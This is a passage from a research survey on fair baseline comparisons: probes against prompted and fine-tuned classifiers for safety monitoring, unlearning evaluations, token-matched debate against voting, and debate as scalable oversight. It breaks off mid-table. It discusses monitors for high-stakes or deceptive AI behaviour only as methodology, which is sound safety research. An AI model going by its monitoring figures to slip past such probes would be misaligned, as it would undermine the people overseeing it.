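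Unlike *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) includes fine-tuning. It compares OpenAI's ready-made detector of personal data with a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model. On medical text, the ready-made detector had an F1 score of 0.464, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.358 with 100 labelled examples, 0.444 with 500 and 0.473 with 1,000. On a dataset in French, German and Spanish, the fine-tuned model was already ahead with 100 examples, so the number of labelled examples it needs to overtake the ready-made detector can vary widely between datasets.

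Fine-tuning can also fail completely on small datasets. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026), models fine-tuned from scratch on 50 or 200 English examples repeatedly learned to give every text the same label. Only models trained on 500 examples reliably avoided this. Small leads can also be due to chance. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a fine-tuned model beat a much faster baseline on two questions about one user's emails at some training sizes between 100 and 400 labels. It led by fewer than three emails, and it fell behind when trained on all the labels.

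A matched study would plot each method's score against the total number of labels, on a logarithmic scale from perhaps 10 to 10,000. At each size, the researchers would use the same examples for every method, split them between training and choosing settings, and repeat the measurement with several random samples. A fixed prompt or a plain SAE feature would appear as a horizontal line. AxBench has such a curve for only one method, ReFT-r1, on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples, so it cannot show where the methods' curves cross.

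### Probes against fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes and fine-tuned language models on the same synthetic dataset and tested them on six other datasets. The costs below are approximate numbers of arithmetic operations per token:

| Classifier | Training examples | Mean AUC | Cost per token |
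|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | about 8,000 | 0.916 | 16,000 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | about 8,000 | 0.887 | 8,000 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | about 8,000 | above both probes | 16 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.877 | 16 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | none | 0.929 | 140 billion |

The 70B probe also beat a fine-tuned 12B Gemma model, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect they did not tune Gemma well enough. When both methods used the 8B Llama model and the same training data, fine-tuning beat the probe. With less data, the 70B probe learned more efficiently than the fine-tuned 8B model, which suggests that their performance curves cross somewhere below 8,000 examples.

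The prompted scores are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives different values, 0.970 for the 70B model and 0.916 for the 8B one. The larger model's lead over the probe could therefore be 0.013 or 0.054. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe also caught fewer of the high-stakes conversations than the best language model did (43% compared with 55%).

McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probes further on examples from the same sources as the test data. Just 32 of these examples helped, and with more the probes beat the prompted 70B model. But the fine-tuned models got none of these examples, as the researchers acknowledge, and the prompts didn't include any either. So a little relevant data helps a probe a lot, but the result doesn't show that a probe makes better use of such data than fine-tuning or prompting would.

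For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues combined false alarms and missed cyberattacks into one weighted error. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%. The best probe reached 2.38%, but training it on very long texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe they selected for further tests, which used only short texts, reached 2.64%. It beat the smallest prompted model, Flash Lite, at 3.71%, and a simple linear probe, at 6.18%. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models, but their results table shows lower errors for Flash and Pro.

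The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models, but they also made more use of labels. Cybersecurity experts labelled attacks and harmless look-alikes for training, and Kramár and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of 100 random seeds and the threshold that minimised the weighted error. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to tune to those weights. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned classifier, so it is unclear whether a small one would have made better use of the same labels. When Flash handled the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

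These low compute requirements assume that the monitored model has already processed the text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that the system must also have kept the activations, because without them a probe needs a full pass through the model. It compares a method based on sets of ten labelled pairs with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier trained on an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Anyone can download Llama Guard, so its users don't have to collect those labels again. As with SAEs, it makes sense to give separate figures for data that someone else has already collected and data that each new user must collect.

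### Steering and fine-tuning on logic problems

A study from February 2026 compared steering, fine-tuning and prompting on the same task, but matched their data only in part. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models whether short arguments were logically valid. Models tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that dolphins live in the desert. The steering method trains small networks to predict the activations the model would have if letters replaced the meaningful words, and moves the real activations towards them. The score is accuracy multiplied by (1 − bias), where bias is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matches their validity and those where the two conflict. These are the English results, in percent:

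| Model | Unchanged | Step-by-step prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

Steering and fine-tuning used the same 2,780 English arguments, but steering also learned from a version of each argument written with letters. It used labels to select the versions the model had judged correctly. Fine-tuning on these versions too would have been a simple way to match the data. The steering scores are averages over three splits of the data, while the fine-tuning and prompting scores come from only one.

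Maraia and colleagues also tested the methods in nine other languages. On the three models tested with both methods, fine-tuning beats steering by 85.4 to 83.5 in six widely used languages and by 66.9 to 63.8 in three languages with less training text. Their overall averages slightly favour steering, by 85.6 to 85.4 and 68.4 to 66.9 respectively, because the steering averages cover six models and the fine-tuning averages only three.

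### When needing less data is the advantage

People who develop probes and steering methods can object that giving every method thousands of labels hides one of their main benefits. This objection is reasonable, and learning curves can test it. Researchers can compare how many labels each method needs to reach a given score, instead of comparing scores at a fixed number of labels. In the invented example above, the probe needs 140 labels to reach an AUC of 0.85, and the fine-tuned model needs about 640. For a target of 0.92, the fine-tuned model needs 2,100 labels, and the probe never reaches the target. The comparison should also include a prompt without examples and a prompt with a few labelled examples, since either might reach the target with fewer labels than the probe.

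The value of this saving depends on the task. At AxBench's prices, 500 fewer labels would save about three cents. Real examples of an AI system deceiving its users are much harder to get, while examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that probes trained on one to ten positive examples generally did better with many negative examples than with an equal number of each. A comparison for this kind of monitoring should therefore limit only the positive examples and let every method, including fine-tuning, use as many negative ones as it can.

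## How do unlearning methods rank when all of them are tuned?

Even when researchers tune every unlearning method, the ranking depends on how they weigh forgetting against retained ability. Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, often does about as well as negative preference optimization (NPO) when both are tuned. Some newer methods score higher than either in the largest recent comparisons, but none comes first under every scoring rule.

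### The losses and their weights

Let ℓ = −log p(y|x) be the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model finds the correct answer y to a question x unlikely. If E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set, the losses of three common methods are:

- Gradient ascent: −E_F[ℓ]
- Gradient difference: −E_F[ℓ] + λ · E_R[ℓ]
- NPO: (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)] + λ · (retain term)

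Gradient ascent has no loss weights, so the learning rate and the length of training determine how much the model forgets. Since ℓ has no upper limit, training can always reduce the loss by making the forgotten answers less likely, which eventually ruins the model. In gradient difference, λ sets the weight of ordinary training on the retain set.

In NPO, p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer. The forget part of its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

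w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so training slows down. The weight β controls how soon this happens. When an answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, w is still 0.89 if β is 0.1, but only 0.18 if β is 1. For the retain term, some implementations use the ordinary loss and others use the KL divergence, which penalises any change in the model's predictions on retain data. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty is another simple method, usually called KL.

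RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes activations instead of answers. It pushes activations on forget texts towards a random vector and keeps those on retain texts close to their original values. Its main settings are the layer, the length of the random vector and the weight of the retain term.

For all these methods, a higher learning rate usually increases forgetting and reduces retained ability. A team can therefore make its method look good at either forgetting or retaining ability by choosing a learning rate that favors it.

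### How a scoring rule picks the winner

To rank methods, or to choose among settings of one method, researchers usually combine forgetting and retention into one score. Suppose method A scores 0.90 for forgetting and 0.60 for retention, while method B scores 0.65 and 0.85. Both average 0.75, but other common rules separate them:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.720 | 0.737 | B |
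| Root mean square | 0.765 | 0.757 | A |
| Distance from a perfect score (lower is better) | 0.412 | 0.381 | B |

The harmonic mean penalises an imbalance between the two scores, and the root mean square rewards it. Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean in OpenUnlearning. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a distance to select each method's settings and a root mean square to compare the selected models. This procedure could select one setting of a method and then score it by a measure that ranks a rejected setting higher.

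### Calibrating every model to equal retention

One way to avoid combining the scores is to make retention equal and compare only forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. The model first learns the answers and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

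They measured both goals by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. It is close to 1 if the model needs almost nothing and 0 if it never succeeds. The calibration works as follows:

1. Unlearn with the method, which turns the original weights θ₀ into θ.
2. Mix the two sets of weights: (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ. A smaller α undoes more of the unlearning.
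3. Start with α = 0.5 and measure the mixed model's extraction strength on retain data.
4. If the mixed model keeps at least 90% of the original model's score (95% for the smaller of the two models), try a larger α. Otherwise try a smaller one. Keep halving the interval.
5. Measure extraction strength on the forget set at the final α.

Without calibration, NPO looked like the safest choice. On Llama-2-7B with 5% of the data to forget, it kept a retain score of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for the original model. KL kept 0.20, while gradient ascent and RMU kept nothing. But NPO had also forgotten less than the others. These are the forget scores on the same model after calibration, where lower is better:

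| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| KL | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

KL beat NPO in all three columns and gradient difference beat it in two, although researchers had often dismissed such variants of gradient ascent as ineffective. RMU fell the furthest. On the smaller Phi-1.5, however, NPO beat gradient difference on all three splits and matched or beat KL. Overall, the simple methods now matched NPO but were not clearly better.

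Raising λ from 1, the value NPO's inventors suggested, to 20 improved NPO's calibrated forget score in the 5% task from 0.606 to 0.110. If Wang and colleagues had left NPO at λ = 1, gradient difference would have beaten it easily on this task instead of losing. A larger retain weight probably improves the calibrated score because the unlearned model is less damaged, so the calibration has to restore less of the original. Wang and colleagues recommend λ = 2 for gradient difference, 10 for KL, and 20 for NPO with β = 0.5.

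The tuning was uneven, but in a way that makes the result for simple methods more convincing. For each model and split, gradient difference and KL got eight settings each, NPO got 18 and RMU got 21. Other features of the study make small differences hard to trust:

- Every method used the same learning rate on a given model, which may have suited some better than others.
- Retention was only roughly equal. In the 5% task, the calibrated Llama models kept between 86% and 94% of the original score.
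- The same NPO settings (λ = 1 and β = 0.5) appear in two of the tuning tables, with forget scores of 0.50 and 0.61 for the same task. The gap between NPO and KL in the 5% column is much smaller than that.

Dorna and colleagues also object that extraction strength alone cannot detect some kinds of failure. For example, a model that answers questions about the forgotten authors with gibberish gets a perfect forget score.

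### OpenUnlearning's two rankings

OpenUnlearning puts nine unlearning methods in one code base. Dorna and colleagues compared eight of them on the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B. They say each method got 27 tuning trials, but the grids they list contain only 20 for gradient difference and 24 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities.

They chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, where utility covers retained knowledge and the fluency of answers to questions about the forgotten authors. They argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate here, because a developer knows exactly which data to remove and can check the result before release.

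The final score added a third component, privacy. An outsider can sometimes tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. The privacy score is high if such tests give similar results on the unlearned model and on a model retrained without the forget set. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the tuning because a real developer would not have the retrained model. They then ranked the same tuned models with and without it:

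| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves gradient difference from last of the eight methods to first, and SimNPO from first to sixth. Gradient difference made the forgotten answers so unlikely that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen them.

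The score without privacy rewards forgetting too much, since it ranks the retrained model, which unlearning tries to imitate, below six of the eight methods. The retrained model gets only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess parts of the answers. Even with a utility of 0.99, its harmonic mean is only about 0.47.

The settings for the ranking with privacy were chosen by the same rule, which would have favoured an aggressive version of gradient difference over a gentler one that might have scored better on privacy. Both rankings use identical models, so comparing them shows only the effect of changing the final score. Gradient difference's last place is therefore weak evidence about the best it could do on all three goals.

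### Settings that do not transfer

If the best settings were the same everywhere, researchers could tune each method once and reuse the result. Yang and colleagues argue that they are not. In their illustration, finding good settings takes up to seven runs, and moving to another model or dataset takes six more. They describe this problem without giving detailed results for it, but the tuning tables from Wang and colleagues contain a clear case. For KL on the 10% task, the calibrated forget scores were:

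| Retain weight λ | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.479 |
| 10 | 0.491 | 0.279 |

The better weight for each model was much worse for the other, and the recommended value of 10 suited only Llama.

The training loss is also a poor guide for tuning. Yang and colleagues found that it kept improving throughout unlearning, while the balance between forgetting and retention on test questions first improved and then got worse. They propose replacing most of the tuning with weight mixing, much like the calibration above. They unlearn twice with the default settings and different random seeds. They then search for the best mixture of the original model and the better of the two unlearned models, and mix in the other one afterward. This takes six to eight mixtures and uses about 70% less GPU time than seven tuning runs.

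They tested seven methods on the 10% TOFU task. The scores below combine forgetting and retention by root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 10. BS-T is the newer method that came first on all six models:

| Model | Gradient difference, tuned | NPO, tuned | BS-T, tuned | Gradient difference, mixed | NPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.12 | 5.72 | 7.81 | 7.36 | 7.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.64 | 6.19 | 8.39 | 7.78 | 7.29 |
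| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.23 | 6.62 | 8.06 | 7.19 | 6.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.32 | 5.46 | 7.58 | 7.18 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.37 | 5.77 | 7.97 | 7.29 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.01 | 6.83 | 8.08 | 7.16 | 7.05 |

With seven tuning runs each, gradient difference beat NPO on three of the six models and lost on the other three. With mixing, which restores part of the original model, it won on all six. Mixing helps gradient difference more because it tends to overshoot. It still scored below BS-T, which led by 1.3 to 2.8 points when both were tuned and by 0.7 to 1.1 when both were mixed.

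These scores are less informative than they look, because a model that forgot everything and retained nothing would score 7.07, more than tuned NPO or tuned gradient difference on any of the six models. A second measure gives a clearer reason to prefer the newer method, BS-T. A language model rated answers to questions about the forgotten authors for fluency, relevance, correctness and invented facts. Tuned gradient difference scored below 0.4 on every model, while BS-T scored above 7.3. Mixing raised gradient difference to at most 2.2, so it still gave very poor answers where a retrained model would give fluent but wrong ones.

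### Comparing whole frontiers

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, compared methods across many settings instead of choosing one setting for each. They plotted each method's Pareto frontier, the settings for which no other setting forgets more without losing utility. They ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods, using roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. The benchmarks covered fictitious authors, news articles, Harry Potter books and hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, among other things.

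They summarised each frontier by the area under it. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, which is either a retrained model's score or the score from random guessing. Utility is measured as a fraction of the original model's utility, capped at 1. For each level of forgetting, they took the best utility the method reached at that level or beyond, then averaged these values to get the area.

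PINT, the paper's own method, trains the model so that its activations on the forget set reveal as little as possible about the next token. It had a mean area of 0.95, while no baseline exceeded 0.90, and it came first or within 1% of first on six of eight benchmarks.

The methods differed most clearly on a benchmark of poisoned data. The benchmark adds random noise to some of the model's training inputs and uses a statistical test to check whether the noise left a trace. PINT removed the trace while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best baseline. Every method got nine training runs here, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

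On the other benchmarks, the number of settings tried depended on the method's hyperparameters. Shkabrii and colleagues extended each search until it covered everything from almost no change to full forgetting, and added more settings where the results changed abruptly. This is a sensible way to draw a frontier, but a method with more settings is more likely to produce a good point by chance. They used a single random seed for these runs and took the points directly from the benchmark scores. A lead of 0.05 could therefore be partly due to the search, although the baselines were tuned far more than in most papers.

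The area is also a scoring rule, and it can give two methods the same score when one suits a developer better. Suppose one method can reach half the forgetting target with no loss of utility, or the full target with 60% of its utility left. Its area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Another method that reaches the full target with 80% left has the same area, but it is clearly better for a developer who must remove all of the knowledge. The developer can read the utility at the required level of forgetting from the frontier itself.

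Even when methods are compared on their full frontiers, the results depend on how forgetting is tested. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked questions about the forgotten news articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it matched the retrained model. When they tested whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word, PINT kept 91% of its utility at the point where it matched the retrained model, plain gradient ascent kept 83% and RMU kept 68%. The results also depend on how hard evaluators try to recover the knowledge.

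The choice of retain data matters too. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the jobs and university majors of fictitious people, then tried to remove only the jobs. Both RMU and PINT brought accuracy on the jobs close to guessing. But accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after they tuned its layer and other settings, and only to 97% with PINT. They designed this test to expose a weakness they expected in RMU. The results are good evidence that RMU can damage closely related knowledge, but they did not report results for NPO or gradient difference.

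### Unlearning with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can suppress knowledge without changing the model's weights. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models using features related to biology. Setting these features to zero did little, so they set each one to a negative value whenever it became active. Changing a single feature this way removed some of the knowledge with few side effects. Changing many features to remove more topics caused side effects at least as large as RMU's. The number of features and the size of the negative value control the same trade-off as λ does in gradient difference.

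Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) reported in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that their method balanced forgetting and utility better than leading methods that change the weights. The method uses SAE features to decide whether a prompt concerns the forbidden topic and intervenes only if it does, which protects the model's performance on other prompts. But part of the advantage may come from the detector. A matched baseline would use an equally well-tuned detector, such as a linear probe, and refuse to answer the prompts it flags.

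## Do methods that spend extra tokens or samples beat baselines given the same amount?

Many methods improve a language model's answers by using more compute at inference, such as by sampling several answers, having the model criticise its own work, or having several copies of it debate. These methods often beat a single answer. But on questions with one correct answer, debate usually ties with or loses to a majority vote over independent answers that uses the same number of tokens. The exceptions mostly involve stronger models, mixtures of different models, or tools that check the answers. AI safety researchers also study debate as a way to supervise strong models, which requires different baselines.

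### Voting and best-of-n

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question from a model and returns the most common one. Best-of-n samples n answers and returns the one that a scorer, such as a reward model, rates highest. Both use extra compute to generate answers independently, so they are natural baselines for more elaborate methods.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each sample is right with probability p. For an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

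Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and the sum runs over every k above n/2. If p is 0.6, one sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of nine 73% and a vote of nineteen 81%. If p is 0.4, a vote of nine is right only 27% of the time. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, use this model to explain why voting helps: more samples make the vote almost certainly right on questions where p is above one half, and almost certainly wrong on the rest.

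### Six ways to count

Researchers can measure inference compute in several ways, and each can favour a different method:

- Model calls: these are easy to plan, but a call that reads 5,000 tokens counts the same as one that reads 50. This favours debate, where agents read long transcripts.
- Tokens written: this also ignores the cost of reading.
- Tokens written and read: this charges debate for every answer that an agent rereads. It can also charge a group heavily for repeated instructions. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so the researchers matched only the tokens written.
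- Floating-point operations: these allow comparisons between models of different sizes, but they leave out the time a chip spends moving the model's weights from memory.
- Money: this depends on the provider, which may charge more for writing than for reading and give discounts for repeated text.
- Delay: independent samples can run at the same time, but each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one.

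Suppose three agents debate for three rounds. The question has 100 tokens and every answer has 500, so the agents write 9 × 500 = 4,500 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other two, which adds 3 × 2 × 2 × 500 = 6,000 tokens. Reading the question nine times adds 900. The total is 11,400 tokens, while one independent sample uses 600.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a framework for such comparisons, gives a general formula for the matched number of samples:

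k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. In this example, r is 500/600 and k is 9 + 12r = 19. The result changes if the agents read the whole history, including their own answers, or if the budget is in money:

| What the budget counts | Debate | One sample | Matched samples |
|---|---|---|---|
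| Tokens written | 4,500 | 500 | 9 |
| Tokens written and read, latest answers only | 11,400 | 600 | 19 |
| Tokens written and read, whole history | 18,900 | 600 | 31 |
| Money, if reading costs a fifth as much as writing | 5,880 | 520 | 11 |

On the two-answer question above, using 19 samples instead of 9 raises the baseline's score by eight points, so the number of samples can determine whether the baseline or the debate scores higher. With enough hardware, the samples could also all run at once and finish in about a third of the time the debate takes.

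The budgets don't always have to match exactly. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, a debate shows a gain only if it beats a vote with at least as large a budget. If a vote with a smaller budget already does as well as the debate, there is no need to test a larger one.

### Early comparisons of debate and voting

In a typical debate, each agent answers the question, reads the other answers and revises its own. A vote or a judge then picks the final answer. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested three debate methods and several alternatives with GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. On a medical exam, the best configuration of Society of Mind, the original debate method, scored 64%. Self-consistency, which votes over samples, scored 60%. Medprompt, which also votes over samples but adds worked examples and shuffles the answer options, scored 65%.

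Those are each method's best scores on the test questions, so they favour methods with more configurations to choose from. When Smit and colleagues instead chose settings on other datasets of the same kind, self-consistency and Medprompt did best on the medical questions. They argue that debate is harder to tune, not necessarily worse. When they changed how much the agents were told to agree, one of the weakest debate methods beat every non-debate method they tried. But their evidence that debate is unusually sensitive to its settings is mixed, because self-consistency and single agents were among the methods whose scores varied most.

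Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question on five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require combining facts. Their debate used six agents and three rounds, or 18 calls. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent answers, did best on four datasets and roughly tied on the fifth. The two methods are identical for the first six calls, because the debating agents have not yet read each other's answers, but debate improved more slowly after that. The agents' answers became less varied with each round, so a shared mistake was harder to outvote.

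*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with single agents on nine benchmarks and four models, usually allowing six calls per debate. No debate method significantly beat chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one agent to reason step by step, in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of benchmark and model. In 34 of 45 cases with GPT-4o-mini, however, debate beat a single agent that answered directly. A paper that used only this weaker baseline could therefore report a gain about three times out of four.

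Debate still beat the baselines in some cases. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two debate methods scored 75.4% and 75.9% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 74.0% for self-consistency. On a programming benchmark, AgentVerse scored 85.6% and chain-of-thought 78.1%, but AgentVerse could run its programs and see the results.

Zhang and colleagues also found that debates improved when the agents used a random mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. Society of Mind averaged 76.7% with the mixture, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% when every agent used the same model. They also describe this as a gain over chain-of-thought, but their baseline is the two models' average chain-of-thought score, 72.5%. In their results, chain-of-thought with GPT-4o-mini alone averages 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate, and uses far fewer calls.

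### Equal token budgets

Several studies from 2026 control the budget more strictly. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested small models in the same format as the example above, with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. Against a vote of nine samples, the first two gains disappeared, and on common sense the vote won by 2.3 points. Nine samples match the number of calls in the debate, but not the extra tokens agents use to reread answers. A vote that could also use those tokens would probably have done at least as well. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), Nguyen, Gupta and Le made 980 comparisons with matched token budgets. Voting tied with or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when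 the budget was small, because reading other agents' answers then used a larger share of the tokens.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used a single long line of reasoning as the baseline instead of a vote. They gave single agents and groups the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The questions required several steps, such as finding a person's birthplace and then a fact about that town. These are the average accuracies over four models and two datasets:

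| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

In the sequential group, a planner splits the question into steps for different agents. On average, the groups beat the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, too few for any system to reason usefully. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Asking the single agent for a longer analysis raised its score to 45.5%, so most of that gap came from its original prompt.

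Methods given the same token limit did not always use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 220 to 290 tokens of thinking as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential group. The group still did worse, though the extra thinking should have helped it. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, the sequential group did better than a single agent, perhaps because splitting the task made the noise easier to filter out.

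Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent methods. These methods beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also reported a sampled baseline, but in 53 of those they did not beat the sampled baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, the multi-agent methods scored 4.2 points lower than the baselines on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

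A simple model from *PACE* helps explain why discussion can hurt. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, average accuracy p changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

If a round corrects a fraction a = 0.3 of wrong answers and makes a fraction b = 0.1 of correct answers wrong, it adds 6 points when accuracy is 60% and removes 6 when accuracy is 90%. The break-even accuracy is a/(a + b), or 75%. In an experiment with five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, debate ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

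### Where groups still win

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for multi-agent methods. It tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and estimated running time from floating-point operations and memory transfers. One of the methods was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer separately, the next layer of copies reads and combines their answers, and a last copy writes the final one. With up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer, self-consistency reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

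These scores are the best of 34 configurations on the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two numbers to vary, while voting has one, so they had more chances to score well by luck. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead is weak evidence and mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is somewhat stronger. The result may also depend on the model. In the *PACE* experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting on MMLU-Pro at equal tokens.

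Communication should help most when each agent knows something the others do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle whose clues were divided among five agents. Debate solved 18.2% of the puzzles, and a vote using about the same number of tokens solved 1.0%. Both did worse than guessing, which would have solved 25%, and a debate whose messages came from unrelated puzzles solved 24.8%. One agent with all the clues solved 92.5% using 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the debate. Dividing the information is therefore useful only when a single agent cannot have all of it.

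In customer service, Yang and Shi found that a group of three specialised agents did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons, although the group typically wrote about three to six times as many tokens. The group was seriously flawed because its planning agent could not see descriptions of the available tools. Only about a quarter of that agent's orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. The result is therefore good evidence against this design but weaker evidence against better-designed groups.

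### When extra samples need a way to pick the right one

People who develop more complex methods can object that independent samples are useful only if something can choose among them. Voting works for a multiple-choice question, but two good essays or programs will rarely be identical. It also fails on questions where the right answer is rare. If each sample is right with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of nine is right is

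1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

If 10% of a model's samples are right, a perfect checker would find a right answer among them, while a vote would usually choose a common mistake. An imperfect checker is much less helpful. If it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, of the answers it accepts are right. Drawing more samples and choosing at random among the accepted answers cannot raise accuracy above 53%.

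Tree-of-thoughts generates partial solutions, asks the model to rate them and continues from the promising ones. Wang and colleagues found that with GPT-4 on a number puzzle, it beat voting by a wide margin even at equal budgets, because voting had stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, which was presumably worse at rating partial solutions, it lost to voting.

A debate needs a way to produce its final answer, and the baseline can usually use the same one. AgentVerse should be compared with a baseline that writes several programs, runs them and keeps one that works. For essays and other open-ended text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests drawing independent samples and adding one call that reads them all and selects or combines them. If a debate beats this baseline with the same compute, the repeated discussion helps.

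### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Scalable oversight aims to let people or weak models supervise stronger ones. In debate, one such method, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weak judge decides. The important result is the judge's accuracy, and the scarce resource is usually the judge's attention rather than the debaters' compute.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Their baselines differed in what the judge could read and how much the strong model wrote:

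| Protocol | What the judge reads besides the question | Arguments the strong model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Direct answer with article | The source article | 0 |
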